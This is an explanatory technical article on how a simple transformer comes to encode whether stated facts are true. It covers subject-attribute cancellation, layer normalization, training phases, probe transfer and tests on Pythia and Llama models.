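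Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random, as in "France Rome Japan Cairo". The attributes in a text are therefore either both correct or both wrong, except when a random attribute happens to be correct.

Suppose ρ is 0.8. A model that ignores the first pair does best by always giving "Tokyo" a probability of about 80% after "Japan". A model that checks the first pair can give "Tokyo" nearly 100% after "France Paris" and spread its prediction over all attributes after "France Rome". With many possible attributes, checking lowers the average prediction loss by:

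gain = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit for ρ = 0.5, 0.72 bits for ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits for ρ = 0.99.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that falsehoods also cluster in ordinary text. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labeled certain-false even though the article's statement is true.

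### How a true pair cancels out

Every subject and attribute has its own input component in the activation, which marks that the model has read it, and its own output component, which raises its probability as the next token. Each position also has a marker component. Attention is fixed and uniform, so the activation at position t is:

v(t) = token + position marker + (1/t) × sum over s ≤ t of W × token(s)

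Training shapes only the matrix W. In the trained model, a subject's contribution raises the output component of its correct attribute and lowers the subject's own input component. An attribute's contribution does the opposite for the subject it belongs to. If all the coefficients are 2, for example:

W × France = −2 France(in) + 2 Paris(out)

W × Paris = +2 France(in) − 2 Paris(out)

W × Rome = +2 Italy(in) − 2 Rome(out)

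The contributions of "France" and "Paris" add up to zero, while those of "France" and "Rome" leave a remainder. Layer normalization then divides the activation by its length. The table shows the activation at the attribute, leaving out what W adds for the position markers, which is the same for every statement:

| Component | "France Paris", before | "France Paris", after | "France Rome", before | "France Rome", after |
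|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute's own input component | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Position marker | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 |
| France (in) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Italy (in) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Paris (out) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Rome (out) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Length | 1.41 | 1 | 2.45 | 1 |

After normalization, the size of the position marker alone separates true pairs from false ones, although the marker contains no information about either fact. False pairs leave a remainder that lengthens the vector, so normalization shrinks the marker more than it does for true pairs, which leave no remainder.

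Before normalization, no linear probe can separate true from false for all pairs. Each activation is a part from the subject plus a part from the attribute, so:

v(France, Paris) + v(Italy, Rome) = v(France, Rome) + v(Italy, Paris)

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that any linear probe gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false pairs, so no cutoff can separate the true pairs from the false ones. They also prove that normalization makes the classes separable whenever there is some cancellation.

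The signal can't exist at the first subject, because the model has not yet read the attribute. It can exist at the attribute and at the second subject, since both positions receive contributions from the whole first pair.

### From vector length to confidence

The signal is useful at the second subject, where the model predicts the second attribute. After "France Paris Japan", the Tokyo output component is 2/3 and the activation's length is 1.25, so normalization reduces the component to 0.53. After "France Rome Japan", the remainder increases the length to 1.83, so normalization reduces the same component to 0.37.

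With 20 subjects, 20 attributes and the scaling that Ravfogel and colleagues use, the probability of "Tokyo" is then 77% after the true pair and 30% after the false one. "Paris" also gets 30% after the false pair, because its output component is part of the remainder. Much of the drop comes from this competition, since "Tokyo" would still have fallen to 44% if the vector had not become longer. Ideally, each attribute would get 5% after a false pair.

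Large models can also adjust their confidence through normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that do this without changing which token the model predicts. These neurons write mostly along directions that have little direct effect on any output token.

### Facts first, truth later

In the small model, W first learns which attribute belongs to which subject. The cancelling contributions appear later in training. Ravfogel and colleagues derive this structure for a version without position markers, with W starting at zero, fixed uniform attention and many subjects. The proof takes three large training steps:

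1. A step on predicting the first attribute teaches W the facts.
2. Another step on the same prediction makes W subtract the subject's own input component. Normalization fixes the total length, so shrinking other components strengthens the right answer.
3. A step on predicting the second attribute makes the first attribute's contribution oppose the first subject's, because what remains of the first pair dilutes the right answer.

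The proof fixes the order of these steps, whereas ordinary training works on all predictions at once. The proof also explains the signs of the contributions better than their sizes. By its formulas, the cancelling contributions after the last step are only a few per cent as large as those they oppose.

False texts contribute almost nothing to these steps, so the structure should arise even if every training text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in the model with fixed attention. In that model, the truth direction is a by-product of removing interference from the first pair and doesn't depend on the reward for tracking truth.

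The result changes if the model can also learn where to attend. With only true texts, it learns to ignore the first pair and no truth direction forms. With 99.9% true texts, a truth direction still forms, but later than with more false texts. The benefit of tracking truth may therefore matter because it keeps the model attending to the first pair, although the analysis doesn't explain this case.

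The two phases are clearest in a one-layer model with all parameters trainable, 512 subjects, and ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, truth became linearly decodable at the second subject. The model's confidence in false texts fell at about the same time. As in the theory, probes worked only after normalization.

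Learned attention also changed where the signal appeared. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the number of subjects and the length of the activation vector. The AUROC was 0.49 to 0.62 at the first attribute. At the second subject, it was 0.75 to 0.96, except in models with the shortest vectors (32 numbers), which stayed near chance. The signal is probably weak at the first attribute because the next token is a random subject, so comparing the subject with the attribute there doesn't help predict it.

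### Tests on larger models

A truth direction must come from training, since probes find none in an untrained network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

To get closer to ordinary language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with feed-forward blocks on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. Each model learned a single relation, such as where people work. The models again memorized facts first and encoded truth later, and by the end of training the last layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly.

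They also tested whether false sentences make the pretrained Llama-3-8B less confident in a later fact. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the average true activation minus the average false activation at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. These results fit the idea that the model tracks the reliability of a text. They provide little evidence about cancellation or normalization, and they don't show where the model uses the signal, because the difference was added at all positions.

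Saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B allow a comparison with the order of learning. The inputs were series of four facts in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. The probe predicted which kind of context the model had read, and the entropy difference measures how much less certain the model was after false context:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy difference | Probe AUROC |
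|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Memorization rises fastest early on, and the entropy difference keeps growing after memorization levels off. But all three measures increase together from step 3,000, without the long delay seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a large model. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer model therefore shows that a truth direction can form through this mechanism, but Pythia's probably forms differently.

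### What the mechanism predicts for probe transfer

Ravfogel and colleagues trained separate probes at the attribute and at the second subject, but do not report testing either probe at the other position. The prediction that follows is an inference from their equations, not a result from the paper.

If every subject and attribute is equally common in true and false pairs, the average activation before normalization is the same for both classes. Call it m, and let L_true and L_false be the lengths of true and false activations. After normalization, the difference between the class averages is:

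Δ = m / L_true − m / L_false = (1 / L_true − 1 / L_false) × m

The truth direction at each position is therefore the direction of the average activation there. For a difference-in-means probe trained at position A and tested at position B, the distance between the class averages is proportional to:

w_A · Δ_B ∝ m_A · m_B

In the example, the average at the attribute consists of the marker for position 2 and the attributes' input components. The average at the second subject consists of the marker for position 3, the subjects' input components and the attributes' output components. The two averages share no component, so each probe gives every statement the same score at the other position, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A new probe trained at either position would separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

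This is recomputation, because each position compares the first pair separately. Both use the same matrix W and get remainders of the same form, but their truth directions are at right angles. A non-linear probe could still transfer, for example one that measures the combined size of the subjects' input components and all the output components.

Transfer would succeed if the two averages shared a component, such as a constant the model adds at every position. If their dot product were negative, the probe would score below chance. One could test this in a real model by checking whether the truth direction at a site is parallel to the average activation, and whether the angle between two sites' averages predicts transfer.

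Deeper models can copy the result instead. In four of five training runs of a three-layer model, the model first compared the pair at the attribute, and attention in the second layer then copied the signal to the second subject. As expected with copying, truth becomes decodable one layer later at the second subject than at the attribute. Whether a probe trained at the attribute also works at the second subject depends on how attention transforms the signal.

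### What the simplification leaves out

A one-layer model can't show how a truth direction changes from layer to layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared what attention and the feed-forward parts add to the truth signal in 14 pretrained models. Attention contributed more than the feed-forward part at the layer where truth was easiest to read, as the one-layer model would suggest. One layer later, the feed-forward part worked against the signal, which can't happen in a model without a feed-forward part.

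The one-layer model detects only whether subject and attribute match, so its probe would reverse true and false on negated statements, as early-layer probes do in larger models. Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

**Arithmetic and several relations.** The model only looks up one stored attribute per subject, so it can't explain why truth becomes decodable later for sums in large models. Real subjects also have many attributes, such as a capital and a currency. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that small models stored all of a subject's attributes together in its token vector and used the feed-forward part to select the one requested. To check whether a statement is true, a model would have to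 make this selection before comparing the attribute with the one stated.

In the one-layer model's training texts, false attributes are random, so "true" effectively means "most frequent for this subject". In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on maths problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the right solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of all four sizes assigned the right solution 44% to 49%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being shorter. The study didn't probe activations, but it suggests that a truth direction might not form if falsehoods were as regular and as common as truths.

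The truth signal weakens over a long text because uniform attention divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens read. In the numerical example, the squared length of the remainder at position t is 16/t², which is 4 at the attribute and 0.04 at the twentieth token. If the other tokens added nothing, a false first pair would lengthen the activation at the twentieth token by about 1%. To keep the signal, a model would need to attend selectively to the statement or copy the result to later positions.
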